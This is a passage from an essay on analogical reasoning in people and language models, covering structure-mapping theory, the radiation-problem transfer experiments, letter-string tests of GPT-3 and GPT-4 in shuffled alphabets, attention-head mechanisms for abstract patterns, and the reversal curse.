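| revolves around(planet, sun) | revolves around(electron, nucleus) | Yes |
| cause[attracts(sun, planet), revolves around(planet, sun)] | cause[attracts(nucleus, electron), revolves around(electron, nucleus)] | Yes, and it ties two of the others together |

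Mass belongs to the system and temperature does not, because of how the quantities depend on each other:

F = G · m(sun) · m(planet) / R² = m(planet) · a(planet) = m(sun) · a(sun)

Here F is the force, G the gravitational constant, m mass, R the distance and a acceleration. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more and moves more. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would go round it. Temperature does not appear in the equation. For the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the expression for the attraction, and the rest of the equation keeps the same form.

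Suppose a student knows that a heavy nucleus attracts a light electron, but not how the electron moves. In the solar system, the matching facts explain why the planet goes round the sun. Replacing "planet" with "electron" and "sun" with "nucleus" gives a new statement, that the electron goes round the nucleus. The mapping supplies this statement but does not guarantee that it is true. According to classical physics, an electron moving in a circle would give off energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once, and quantum mechanics later replaced the orbits. Gentner treats the plausibility of a conclusion as separate from the rules that produce it.

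The same terms distinguish analogy from other kinds of comparison. If another star system resembles ours in both attributes and relations, the two are literally similar. A sunflower looks like the sun but shares no relations with it, so they match only in appearance. Someone who says that the atom is a central-force system is applying a known rule, since the rule contains no particular objects whose attributes would have to be dropped. These are differences of degree. As the base becomes more abstract, the comparison becomes less like an analogy and more like applying a rule.

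Gentner also reports some evidence that people interpret analogies in this way. When volunteers explained comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, whereas their descriptions of the objects alone contained more attributes. They also gave the highest ratings for aptness to the comparisons for which they had listed the most relations.

### Letter strings, and why an analogy can have several answers

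The theory starts from relations that somebody has already written down. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) repeats a common criticism of the theory, that it does not explain how people pick out the relevant relations. One of the paper's puzzles shows the difficulty. A horse and a cat each correspond to four asterisks, a chicken to two exclamation marks and an ant to six. A human corresponds to two asterisks, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs and an asterisk marks a mammal. Everyone knows that a horse is a mammal with four legs, but they also know that horses eat grass and pull carts, and they aren't told in advance which facts will matter.

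In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter devised a tiny world made up only of the alphabet for studying this problem, and Melanie Mitchell worked with him to develop Copycat, a program that operated in it. A typical problem is: if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because they describe the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". But "replace the last letter with d" is just as accurate and gives ijd. "Replace every c with d" also fits, and it leaves ijk unchanged because ijk contains no c.

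Systematicity favours ijl, which keeps the relation between a letter and its successor and drops the particular letter d. It helps less with xyz, because z has no successor. One could treat the alphabet as a circle and answer xya. One could also notice that abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz finishes at its end, and so reverse the rule, replacing the first letter with its predecessor. This gives wyz, which few people think of at first but many find the most elegant answer once they have seen it. Nothing in the problem makes the other answers wrong, so a test that accepts only one answer measures agreement with the examiner's taste as well as reasoning. This matters now that researchers give such problems to language models.

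Copycat tried different descriptions of a string while searching for a match, instead of starting from a fixed one. Musker and colleagues point out that this approach has succeeded only in artificial worlds such as letter strings, and that extending it to ordinary concepts would take much work, if it is possible at all.

### The steps, and which of them changes the learner

Outside puzzle books, people who reason by analogy have to find the base, the old case they draw on, themselves. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, divide the work into four steps: forming a representation of each situation, selecting the old case, mapping it to the new one and extending the mapping into a solution. Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat the learning that can follow as a separate process. For the argument about continual learning, it is useful to distinguish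 retrieval, mapping, inference, checking and storage.

Suppose the scaffolding firm starts hiring out temporary fencing, and nobody has told the clerk when billing begins. She remembers how the firm bills for scaffolding, which is retrieval. She matches the fence to the scaffolding, and the removal of the panels to the removal of the poles, which is mapping. She infers that billing starts on the day the fence comes down, and checks this with the yard manager. She may then form and remember a general rule that billing for anything the firm puts up starts on the day the firm takes it down.

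The first four steps need not change her. If she forgot the whole episode overnight, that day's invoice would still be right, and she could work out the next fencing job from the scaffolding again, with the same effort and the same risk of not thinking of the scaffolding. Storage always changes her, because it means she has something tomorrow that she did not have this morning.

A fixed-weight model could in principle carry out the first four steps within its context window, but it needs an outside record for storage. Storage matters more if later analogies build on earlier ones, though that does not settle whether the storage has to be in the weights.

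### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on these steps use a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor cannot operate on a stomach tumour and wants to destroy it with rays instead. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. The solution, which people rarely find without help, is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that only the tumour receives a strong dose.

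Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Mines on the roads let small groups pass but explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down all the roads at once. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the small groups to weak rays. The mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue, so the two problems match only at a slightly more general level, where the full force cannot safely take a single route.

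*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) reports a later series of experiments that used two or three such stories. In another of these stories, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once. The table shows how many students found the solution to the tumour problem.

| What students read first | Hint to use it? | Found the solution | Source |
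|---|---|---|---|
| No analogous story | No | 0–10% | Gick and Holyoak |
| One analogous story | No | 20–41% | Gick and Holyoak |
| One analogous story | Yes | 76–100% | Gick and Holyoak |
| Two analogous stories, without comparing them | No | 16% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Two analogous stories, with a written comparison | No | 47% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| The same, followed by an unrelated task or a week's delay | No | 7–11% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
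| Three analogous stories, with guided comparison, a week earlier | No | 74% | Catrambone and Holyoak |

The gap between the second and third rows is a failure of retrieval. In the experiment that produced the lowest figure, students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved the problem. Without that hint, 3 of 15 did. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, but 12 of the 15 students without the hint said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories.

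A model might fail at an unfamiliar problem for the same reason, even if its training data contained a good analogue, and to an observer this would look like ignorance. The students needed only one sentence to overcome this failure, and it did not specify which story was relevant or how.

Mapping can also be difficult. Gick and Holyoak wrote another version in which the general splits up his troops to put on an impressive parade. It describes his solution in almost the same words as the attack story, and other students judged the two stories about equally likely to suggest using many weak rays. With a hint, however, only 49% of those who read the parade story found at least part of the solution, compared with 76% of those who read the attack story. Structure-mapping theory would predict this, because the parade story lacks most of the relations that connect the solution to the problem.

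### Comparison, and near and far transfer

Comparing two stories may have helped because it led people to the general pattern the stories share, which psychologists call a schema. *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) found that people who described how two stories were alike often arrived at this pattern without being asked for it, and that the quality of their descriptions predicted well whether they went on to solve the new problem. In Gray and Holyoak's version, the schema is that when one large force would do damage on its way to a central target, many small forces that meet there can be used instead. In the 1983 experiments, stating this principle outright did little good after a single story but helped a lot alongside two stories.

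In the 1989 experiment, reading two stories without comparing them was no better than reading one. After a hint, the students who had not compared the stories did as well as those who had (74% and 68%). This suggests that comparing the stories helped students notice the analogy but made little difference to how well they used it once someone pointed it out. These figures are rough because each group had only 19 students. Comparison has also helped people with tasks other than puzzles. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) reports that novice negotiators who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same cases separately.

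Half an hour of unrelated work removed the benefit almost as completely as a week's delay did, so Catrambone and Holyoak attribute the loss more to the change of setting than to the passage of time. Students who believe they have moved on to a different experiment have little reason to think back to the last one.

Two changes restored the effect. Rewording the problem to stress that the rays must arrive "all at once", as the soldiers do, raised the rate after a week from 7% to 23%. Adding a third story and detailed questions about goals, obstacles and methods raised it to 74%. The design does not show how much the story and the questions each contributed, and the 74% figure comes from only 23 students.

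Transfer means using something learned in one situation in another. It is near if the two situations are alike in subject matter, appearance and setting, and far if they share little except their structure. Going from a fortress to a tumour is far transfer. Holyoak and Koh tested a nearer case. Some psychology students had met the radiation problem in their textbook, and three to seven days later they had to work out how to mend the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Although no one mentioned the textbook, 81% of them thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks left the problem out.

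Holyoak and Koh's explanation is that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and a memory comes to mind once enough features point to it. A laser therefore reminds people of X-rays much more readily than an army does. Retrieval relies heavily on surface features, even though they don't affect whether the solution will work. Holyoak and Koh call a feature structural if it affects the chance of reaching the goal. If the hospital had only one ray machine, for example, the difference would be structural because the general's plan would no longer work. Gentner instead separates surface from structure by the logical form of the statement. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports that researchers have since disputed the general claims that people often miss useful analogies and that surface features guide retrieval.

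How far a transfer is also depends on what the learner has stored. The tumour problem is a far transfer for someone who knows only the fortress story. Someone who already has the schema can treat it as another instance of a familiar kind of problem, which is closer to applying a rule than to drawing an analogy. Gentner describes a man trying to understand how water flows through a narrowed pipe. He first compared it to water in a hose, then to a train changing speed, and finally stated the general principle that the water speeds up and its pressure drops where the pipe is narrow. To state that principle, he had to build a new structure that fits many different objects, which is more than a temporary match between two.

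### Learning without new observations

Comparing things lets people do something they could not do before, even though it gives them no new facts about the world. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, treats comparison as one of several ways to learn without new input, along with explaining something to oneself, mental simulation and reasoning. A person may know that it is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, but still drive there because she has not combined the two facts. Charles Darwin already knew a good deal about animal breeding and wild species, and comparing them led him to new conclusions about natural selection.

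Lombrozo explains the apparent paradox that old knowledge can yield new knowledge by distinguishing between having information somewhere in the mind and having it in a usable form. Thinking rearranges the information to suit the present purpose. A mind with limited resources does better to work out the consequences of an observation as it needs them than to work out every one when it first makes the observation.

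Lombrozo cautions that most experiments on analogy are not pure cases of learning by thinking, because the experimenter chooses the examples and so supplies information. Better evidence comes from studies in which everyone gets the same examples and only some people compare them. In Catrambone and Holyoak's first experiment, which has this form, comparison alone accounted for the difference between 16% and 47%. In another study that Lombrozo describes, people who looked for similarities and differences between two groups of robots were more likely to discover a subtle rule that separated the groups.

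Language models can benefit in a similar way. In analogical prompting, the user asks a model to come up with three to five relevant but varied examples and explain their solutions before it attempts a new problem. Lombrozo reports that this beat several leading methods on mathematics and programming questions, though not always by much, and that nobody knows whether the process resembles human comparison. The model generates the examples from its own weights, so here too the gain comes without new observations.

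## Tests of analogical reasoning in language models

Between 2022 and 2024, psychologists and computer scientists argued over whether language models can reason by analogy. Much of the argument was about Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles, because an experimenter can shuffle the alphabet without changing the rest of the puzzle. Every model in the dispute had fixed weights, so the results are directly relevant to premise 2.

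### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, with people, mostly students in Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy problem. GPT-3 had no special training for any of the tasks.

The researchers' most original test was a set of number grids modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture test of general reasoning. A simple grid has the rows 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, and the answer is 6. Harder grids combine up to three rules or use a logical rule, such as one column holding every digit found in the other two. The researchers had invented the format, so it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 still did better than the average of 40 students, though the best student made no mistakes. GPT-3's odds of filling a blank correctly were 1.88 times the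 students' odds. On grids that the students got right half the time, that ratio would mean GPT-3 got about 65% right.

On letter strings, the ratio was 1.76 when GPT-3 was compared with 57 students. GPT-3 and the students tended to struggle with the same puzzles. Their scores across puzzle subtypes had a correlation of 0.7, and both did worse when the target differed from the example in more ways, such as having every letter doubled or running backwards. In multiple-choice verbal analogies, GPT-3 matched or beat people on three collections of problems and scored slightly lower on a fourth.

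GPT-3 did worse than 54 students, however, at deciding which of two stories had the same pattern of causes as a third. Its odds of choosing correctly were 0.37 times theirs, and when the stories differed in characters and setting, its choices were not significantly better than guessing.

Webb and colleagues also tried the tumour problem on GPT-3, as an informal demonstration. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. Given the fortress story first, it proposed converging rays. When the prompt also included two irrelevant stories, it went back to the injection, and it recovered the better solution only after being told to consider the earlier stories, a hint that Gick and Holyoak's students had also needed. Once the story left the context window, GPT-3 returned to the injection, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had "learned nothing from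 processing the analogy". GPT-3 had mapped the analogy successfully but failed to store it, which matters for premise 3.

### The same puzzle in a shuffled alphabet

Letter-string puzzles are old, and a number of web pages discuss them. Webb and colleagues had conceded during peer review that GPT-3 might have trained on some. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, argued that a test cannot show reasoning about new problems unless it rules this out, so they shuffled the alphabet into the order xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse.

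The table shows one puzzle in both alphabets. Each letter on the right has the same position in the shuffled alphabet as its counterpart on the left has in the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| String to change | i j k l | t n j r |
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the given alphabet | i j k m | t n j q |
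| Replace the last letter with the next one in the ordinary alphabet | i j k m | t n j s |
| Copy the new letter from the example | i j k e | t n j w |

A solver who understands the rule and one who has only memorised that m follows l give the same answer in the ordinary alphabet, but different answers in the shuffled alphabet, where the prompt puts q, not s, after r.

Hodel and West also lengthened the steps from one place to two, so that a b c d becomes a b c f. They gave 121 students 18 puzzles each and gave GPT-3 50 puzzles of each type. The students did about equally well on every version. With both the shuffled alphabet and the longer steps, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same on the other two, which involve deleting a repeated letter or putting a string in order, and so don't require a letter that is not already in the string.

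To check whether GPT-3 could handle the new format, Hodel and West gave it easier versions, including the shuffled alphabet with steps of one. They concluded that it could because, with one exception, it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. That standard is lenient, so GPT-3 may have partly misunderstood the task.

### More alphabets, moved blanks and reworded stories

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger set of tests with a better check. They made 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and others from symbols that were not letters. They compared 263 people, recruited online, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

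On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well in a strange alphabet as in the ordinary one, but the models became less accurate as the alphabet became stranger, and did worst with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, whose targets differed from the example in three further ways, both people and models did poorly in every alphabet (26% for people, 20% for GPT-4). People also did much worse with symbols once the puzzle had one extra complication. So people were clearly less affected than the models by strange alphabets only on easy puzzles.

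For the check, the experimenters showed each model an alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time, even where letters had moved. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82% of the time in those cases. GPT-4 failed many puzzles even though it could answer the question they seemed to depend on.

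Lewis and Mitchell altered the number grids by either moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell or replacing the digits with symbols. A different group of people solved each version.

| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Replacing digits with symbols made little difference, so the models' ability to apply a rule such as "the same thing all along the row" did not depend on digits. Lewis and Mitchell left out rules about increasing numbers, since symbols have no natural order. Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points, although GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine checks. One plausible reason is that pre-training consists of predicting what comes next, and the puzzle is a continuation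 only when the blank is in the last cell. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation.

In the story task, the order of the answers affected GPT-4 but not people. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way. The experimenters noticed that the right story often followed the original almost sentence by sentence, so a solver could match the wording and ignore the causes. When they rewrote the right stories to remove this clue, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those two drops may be due to chance.

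### Whether the altered puzzles test counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to their critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, arguing that the shuffled alphabet adds a second task. A solver has to convert each letter into its position in an unfamiliar list, which requires counting, and language models of the time counted badly. A model that reasons well by analogy might therefore score low because it counts poorly.

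They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run a short computer program and use the result in its answer. One puzzle asked what k w b f becomes if q a h v becomes q a h m. GPT-4 wrote a program that stored the shuffled alphabet as a list and looked up the position of each letter. The letters of the first string were at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, counting from zero, and those of the second were at 12, 13, 14 and 17. GPT-4 itself inferred from these positions that the last letter moves on by two places. It then had the program find the letter two places after f, which is t, and answered k w b t. Nobody had told it to use a program in this way or that positions mattered.

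With this help, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about the same as two groups of nearly a hundred people each. Without it, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. Its scores were almost identical on a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers had just made up, which rules out leaked answers. Many of its errors were also reasonable, with 46% following from another rule that fitted the example, compared with 39% of the errors made by Lewis and Mitchell's participants.

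But the experiment does not isolate counting. Without the program, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With the program, it could write out its reasoning at length, and the researchers had it try again when it declined to answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the written reasoning. The scores were also very uneven. GPT-4 with the program solved none of the 20 puzzles that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, although 16 of its 20 answers fitted another possible rule.

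One group of errors fits both interpretations. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten puzzles in which it had to extend a sequence with the letter two places after the last one. In these cases it had not used the program to examine the example, and it assumed a step of one. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence of trouble with counting. But one is also the usual step in such puzzles, so a solver relying on habit would make the same mistake.

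Lewis and Mitchell reject the objection's premise. They would point out that turning t n j r into t n j q requires only seeing that q is next to r, not knowing that r is the twelfth letter. GPT-4 could nearly always identify the adjacent letter when asked. Their argument is convincing for steps of one but less so for longer steps. It also doesn't account for the fact that naming the next letter on request is easier than noticing, without being told, that the example replaced a letter with the next one. A model may have both skills and still fail to combine them, as the networks of Thomm and colleagues did.

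Difficulty with counting probably explains part of the drop on letter strings, but it cannot explain the drop on grids with a moved blank. Whether running a program is a humanlike way to solve the puzzle matters little for premise 2, because the program let GPT-4 solve puzzles with the shuffled alphabet without any change to its weights.

### Children and symbol lists

Adults have decades of practice at puzzles, so comparing models with adults may favour people. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared four language models with 62 adults and about 40 Dutch schoolchildren aged seven to nine. All were given five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in Greek letters, then in a made-up list of keyboard symbols. Each model went through the set about 55 times with slightly different letters.

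| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children in the alphabet most familiar to it, but 19 points lower with symbols. It was given the ordered list with every puzzle, along with its own attempts at the earlier ones. The children had a similar advantage from practice, and they seem to have treated the symbols as another alphabet.

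In separate checks, all four models could repeat a symbol when the rule required it, but they had trouble going back one place in the symbol list or forward two. Stevenson and colleagues link this to training on next-word prediction, which gives a model much more practice at going forward one step than at anything else. But Claude 3.5's analogies still got worse with symbols, even though it could name a symbol's neighbours about as well as a Latin letter's. The models also sometimes copied the new letter straight from the example (13% of GPT-4o's answers and 21% of Gemma's), which neither the adults nor the children did.

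Stevenson and colleagues suggest that a model can solve such analogies only if its weights already represent the alphabet, and that it cannot build an adequate representation from a list in the prompt. This would be strong evidence for premises 2 and 3 together if it were generally true, but the experiment is too restrictive to establish that. The researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, enough only for the solution, so no model could work through the list in writing. GPT-4 had done much better with a shuffled alphabet when it had room to write and a program to help. The scores do show that the models of 2024 were poor at using an unfamiliar list in a single quick step, though larger models did better even then.

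### Mapping meanings onto symbols

Another drawback of letter strings as a test of analogy is that the letters mean nothing. Musker and colleagues instead used puzzles with ordinary words, such as the one that encodes animals in asterisks and exclamation marks. Another pairs square with C C C, rectangle with c c c and circle with C C. The answer for oval is c c, because the stretched shape gets lower-case letters. They gave these puzzles to 194 people, mostly students, and to several models, and focused on the three best models, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1.

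On the basic version of the shape puzzle, none of the three models (Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama) was significantly worse than the students. A harder version mixed body parts and clothes. Torso was paired with V, shirt with V # V, and head with M, and the solver had to work out that hat goes with M # M. Anyone who ignored the words would be right a quarter of the time. Claude 3 and the students got about 70% right, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35%.

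In the animal puzzles and others like them, Claude 3 did about as well as the students in all four versions. GPT-4 did better than the students when it had to track two categories at once, such as a relative's sex and generation (about 70% against 40%). Its score dropped to between 20% and 30% when the answer required a particular number of symbols, such as six exclamation marks. This supports Webb and colleagues, since GPT-4 seems to have trouble with numbers rather than with analogy.

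Other failures did not involve numbers. When the experimenters changed the order of the lines in the shape puzzle, all three models did much worse, while the students did as well as before. The experimenters then replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as banana, fireplace, bean and plug. The symbols alone were enough to solve these puzzles, and with no words at all GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time. With the unrelated words, GPT-4 scored about 60 points lower than on the basic version, Claude 3 about 50 points lower and the students about 15 points lower. The students evidently noticed that the words were useless and ignored them. Asking Claude 3 to reason step by step helped little, so a lack of room to write out its reasoning was not its main problem.

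### How a network can represent an abstract pattern

Scores alone cannot settle whether a model uses a general procedure, since a large collection of habits could produce many of the same answers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama 3, in its version with 70 billion weights, a pattern made from arbitrary words. For example:

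lamp fish lamp, cloud ten cloud, river spoon …

The missing word is "river", because each group has the form ABA. In other prompts the groups had the form ABB, so the missing word would be "spoon". Llama was right 95% of the time after two complete groups. The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

The components that do the work are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The share that position i takes from position j is

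w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, d is the length of these lists and the sum runs over all positions up to i. The head's output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. A head therefore draws mostly on positions whose keys match the current query.

Yang and colleagues propose that Llama solves the pattern in three stages. In the early layers, certain heads at the second "lamp" attend mainly to the first "lamp", because the two words match. The value they retrieve encodes the first "lamp"'s position in its group and little about the word itself, so their output amounts to "same as the first item", which is the variable A. Their output at the second "cloud" is much the same, although the two groups share no words.

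In the middle layers, a second set of heads, acting at the end of the prompt, predicts that A comes next because A was the last variable in both complete groups. In the late layers, a third set finds the word that A stands for in the unfinished group, "river", and makes it the likely output.

To test this account, the researchers took activity from one prompt and inserted it into another, a technique called patching. Suppose that one prompt contains "lamp fish lamp" and the other "fish lamp lamp". Both groups end in lamp, but lamp is A in the first and B in the second. If the early heads carried only the identity of the word, transferring their output at the last lamp would change nothing. In fact it pushed Llama towards the answer that the other rule would give. The researchers measured the size of the push as

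s = [f*(y*) − f*(y)] − [f(y*) − f(y)]

Here f is the score the model gives a word before patching, and f* is the score after. The original answer is y, and y* is the answer under the other rule. In an invented example, river scores 10 and spoon 6 before patching, and river scores 7 and spoon 9 afterwards, so s = (9 − 7) − (6 − 10) = 6.

The researchers also disabled heads, starting with those with the highest values of s, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead disabled the least involved heads in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of them for a comparable effect. So Llama needed these heads for the task, and changing their output changed the answer in the predicted direction.

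This is good evidence that a fixed-weight model can apply a pattern to words it has never seen together. But ABA and ABB are one very simple kind of pattern, which depends only on whether two items are the same. Letter-string problems also depend on the order of a list, and Yang and colleagues did not study how a model represents that. They also found that the variables were impure, because the heads' output still contained some information about the particular words. They think this may explain why language models, and perhaps people, reason better about some subjects than others.

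### Where the mechanism comes from

Something in the training must have produced these heads, since no one designed them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied the training data. They replaced the network's internal representation of one rule with that of the other and counted how often it switched to the other rule's answer. A network that represents the rule abstractly should switch nearly always.

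With 200 training examples, the networks almost never switched and did not solve new examples. They always switched with 100,000. Larger vocabularies also made switching more common. Networks trained with 100 different words could solve new examples but switched only 5% of the time, so they were probably relying on statistics about the words. With 500 words or more, they switched almost every time. When the vocabulary stayed at 100 words, raising the number of rules from two to ten increased the switching rate from 5% to 95%. In some networks with small vocabularies, much longer training eventually raised the rate too.

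Another experiment deliberately trained a habit into networks. During training, some words appeared only in the role of A and others only in the role of B, and the experimenters swapped the roles for the test. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed this test, although they did nearly perfectly when the roles stayed the same. Networks with a large vocabulary passed both tests. The test with swapped roles is a small-scale version of the shuffled alphabet, and the same kind of network can pass or fail it depending on how varied its training was.

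A plain network without attention did equally well after about twice as many training steps, so attention was not essential. Raventós and colleagues had found a similar dependence on variety with their regression tasks. The parallel with large language models is incomplete, because Li and Webb's transformers developed only the first of Llama's three sets of heads and applied the rule in a different way.

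### Altered puzzles and premise 2

If a model does worse when the alphabet is shuffled and people do not, the model must have depended on the ordinary alphabet more than people did. The drop supports premise 2 to that extent, because the model's skill did not fully carry over to a puzzle with the same structure, even though the prompt gave the new order.

A drop in performance is weaker evidence that models can generalise only a short way by analogy, because the cause may be another skill or the test conditions, as with GPT-4's trouble with numbers and the limit of ten tokens. The evidence is better when the model demonstrably has the necessary skills and still fails, as with the grids with a moved blank and the puzzles with meaningless words. In these cases, the model seems not to recognise which part of the prompt matters.

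None of the studies that compared models with people included a model trained to reason at length before answering. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left such models out because they were checking claims about simple prompts. A reasoning model would probably have less trouble with a shuffled alphabet, since o1-preview could follow the paper chase on which GPT-4 had scored zero, but this is an inference from a different task. Whether the order of the lines or irrelevant words would still mislead such models is harder to guess. The scores from 2022 to 2024 therefore cannot establish how well the models of 2026 reason by analogy.

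These experiments don't favour learning in the weights either, since none of them compared a fixed-weight model with one that had continued training. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on Hodel and West's alphabet would probably have raised its score on that alphabet. It might also have given GPT-3 a second habit, as useless as the first in the next shuffled alphabet. The scaffolding firm's assistant could acquire a similar habit if training on old invoices taught it to use the dismantling date every time, including for the one customer whose contract specifies otherwise.

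## Whether learning in context or in the weights generalises better

Premise 4 of the argument is that learning in the weights can do what context and notes cannot. It rests on a rarely stated assumption that a model can use knowledge more freely once it is in the weights. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same sentences as training data and, separately, in the prompt, then asking questions that the sentences answer only indirectly. In most of these tests, the model does better when the sentences are in the prompt.

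### The reversal curse

Suppose the scaffolding firm fine-tunes its assistant on a list of depots, with every line in the form "Teresa Quill runs the Harlow depot". The assistant can then say which depot Teresa Quill runs, but it gives the wrong name when a customer asks who runs the Harlow depot. If someone pastes the line into the prompt, it answers both questions correctly.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found this pattern with invented celebrities. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington directed a film", and 30 others that gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

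| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The experimenters also looked at probabilities, because training might have made the right answer more likely even when the model still answered wrongly. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better, nor did models also trained on other celebrities in both orders. But when the prompt contained the sentence, even the smallest GPT-3 reversed at least 96% of the facts.

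The usual shorthand for the reversal curse is that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against taking this literally, because swapping two names does not always give a true sentence. The reversed question has to use the inverse relation, so "runs" becomes "is run by".

Real facts show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from one of these pairs, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap. Berglund and colleagues suspect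 that models can usually recall well-known facts in both directions because the web states them in both orders. Facts in a firm's internal records, like those about celebrities' parents, may appear in only one order.

### The direction of prediction

One proposed cause is that a language model learns by predicting what comes next. When it trains on the line about Teresa Quill, part of the error it tries to reduce is

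−ln p(Harlow | Teresa Quill runs the)

The reversed question depends on p(Teresa Quill | the Harlow depot is run by), which does not appear in the error. The update may therefore add information about Harlow to the network's representation of Teresa Quill without adding any about her to its representation of Harlow. Berglund and colleagues call such an update "myopic".

The model does have the information it needs to answer. Suppose the firm has 50 depot managers and the model considers each equally likely to come up. After training, it gives "Harlow" a probability of 0.9 following Teresa Quill's name and 0.002 following each of the others. Bayes' rule then gives

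p(Teresa Quill | Harlow) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 49 × 0.002) ≈ 0.90

To use this formula, the model would have to go through all 50 managers and compare the results. Ordinary training doesn't make it do that when it predicts a single word.

An experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, supports this explanation. They fine-tuned six models on the same invented celebrities and added a multiple-choice test. After training on text that gave each name before its description, the models scored below 4% at producing a name from a description, but they picked the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time. The options put the names in the prompt, so a model could recall each person's description in the direction it had learned.

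Models trained on the opposite order, with descriptions first, could produce the right name 85% to 94% of the time, yet giving them four names to choose from reduced their accuracy to little better than guessing. When Lin and colleagues asked them to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with one of the names, which was the wrong place to start because they had learned these facts with the description first.

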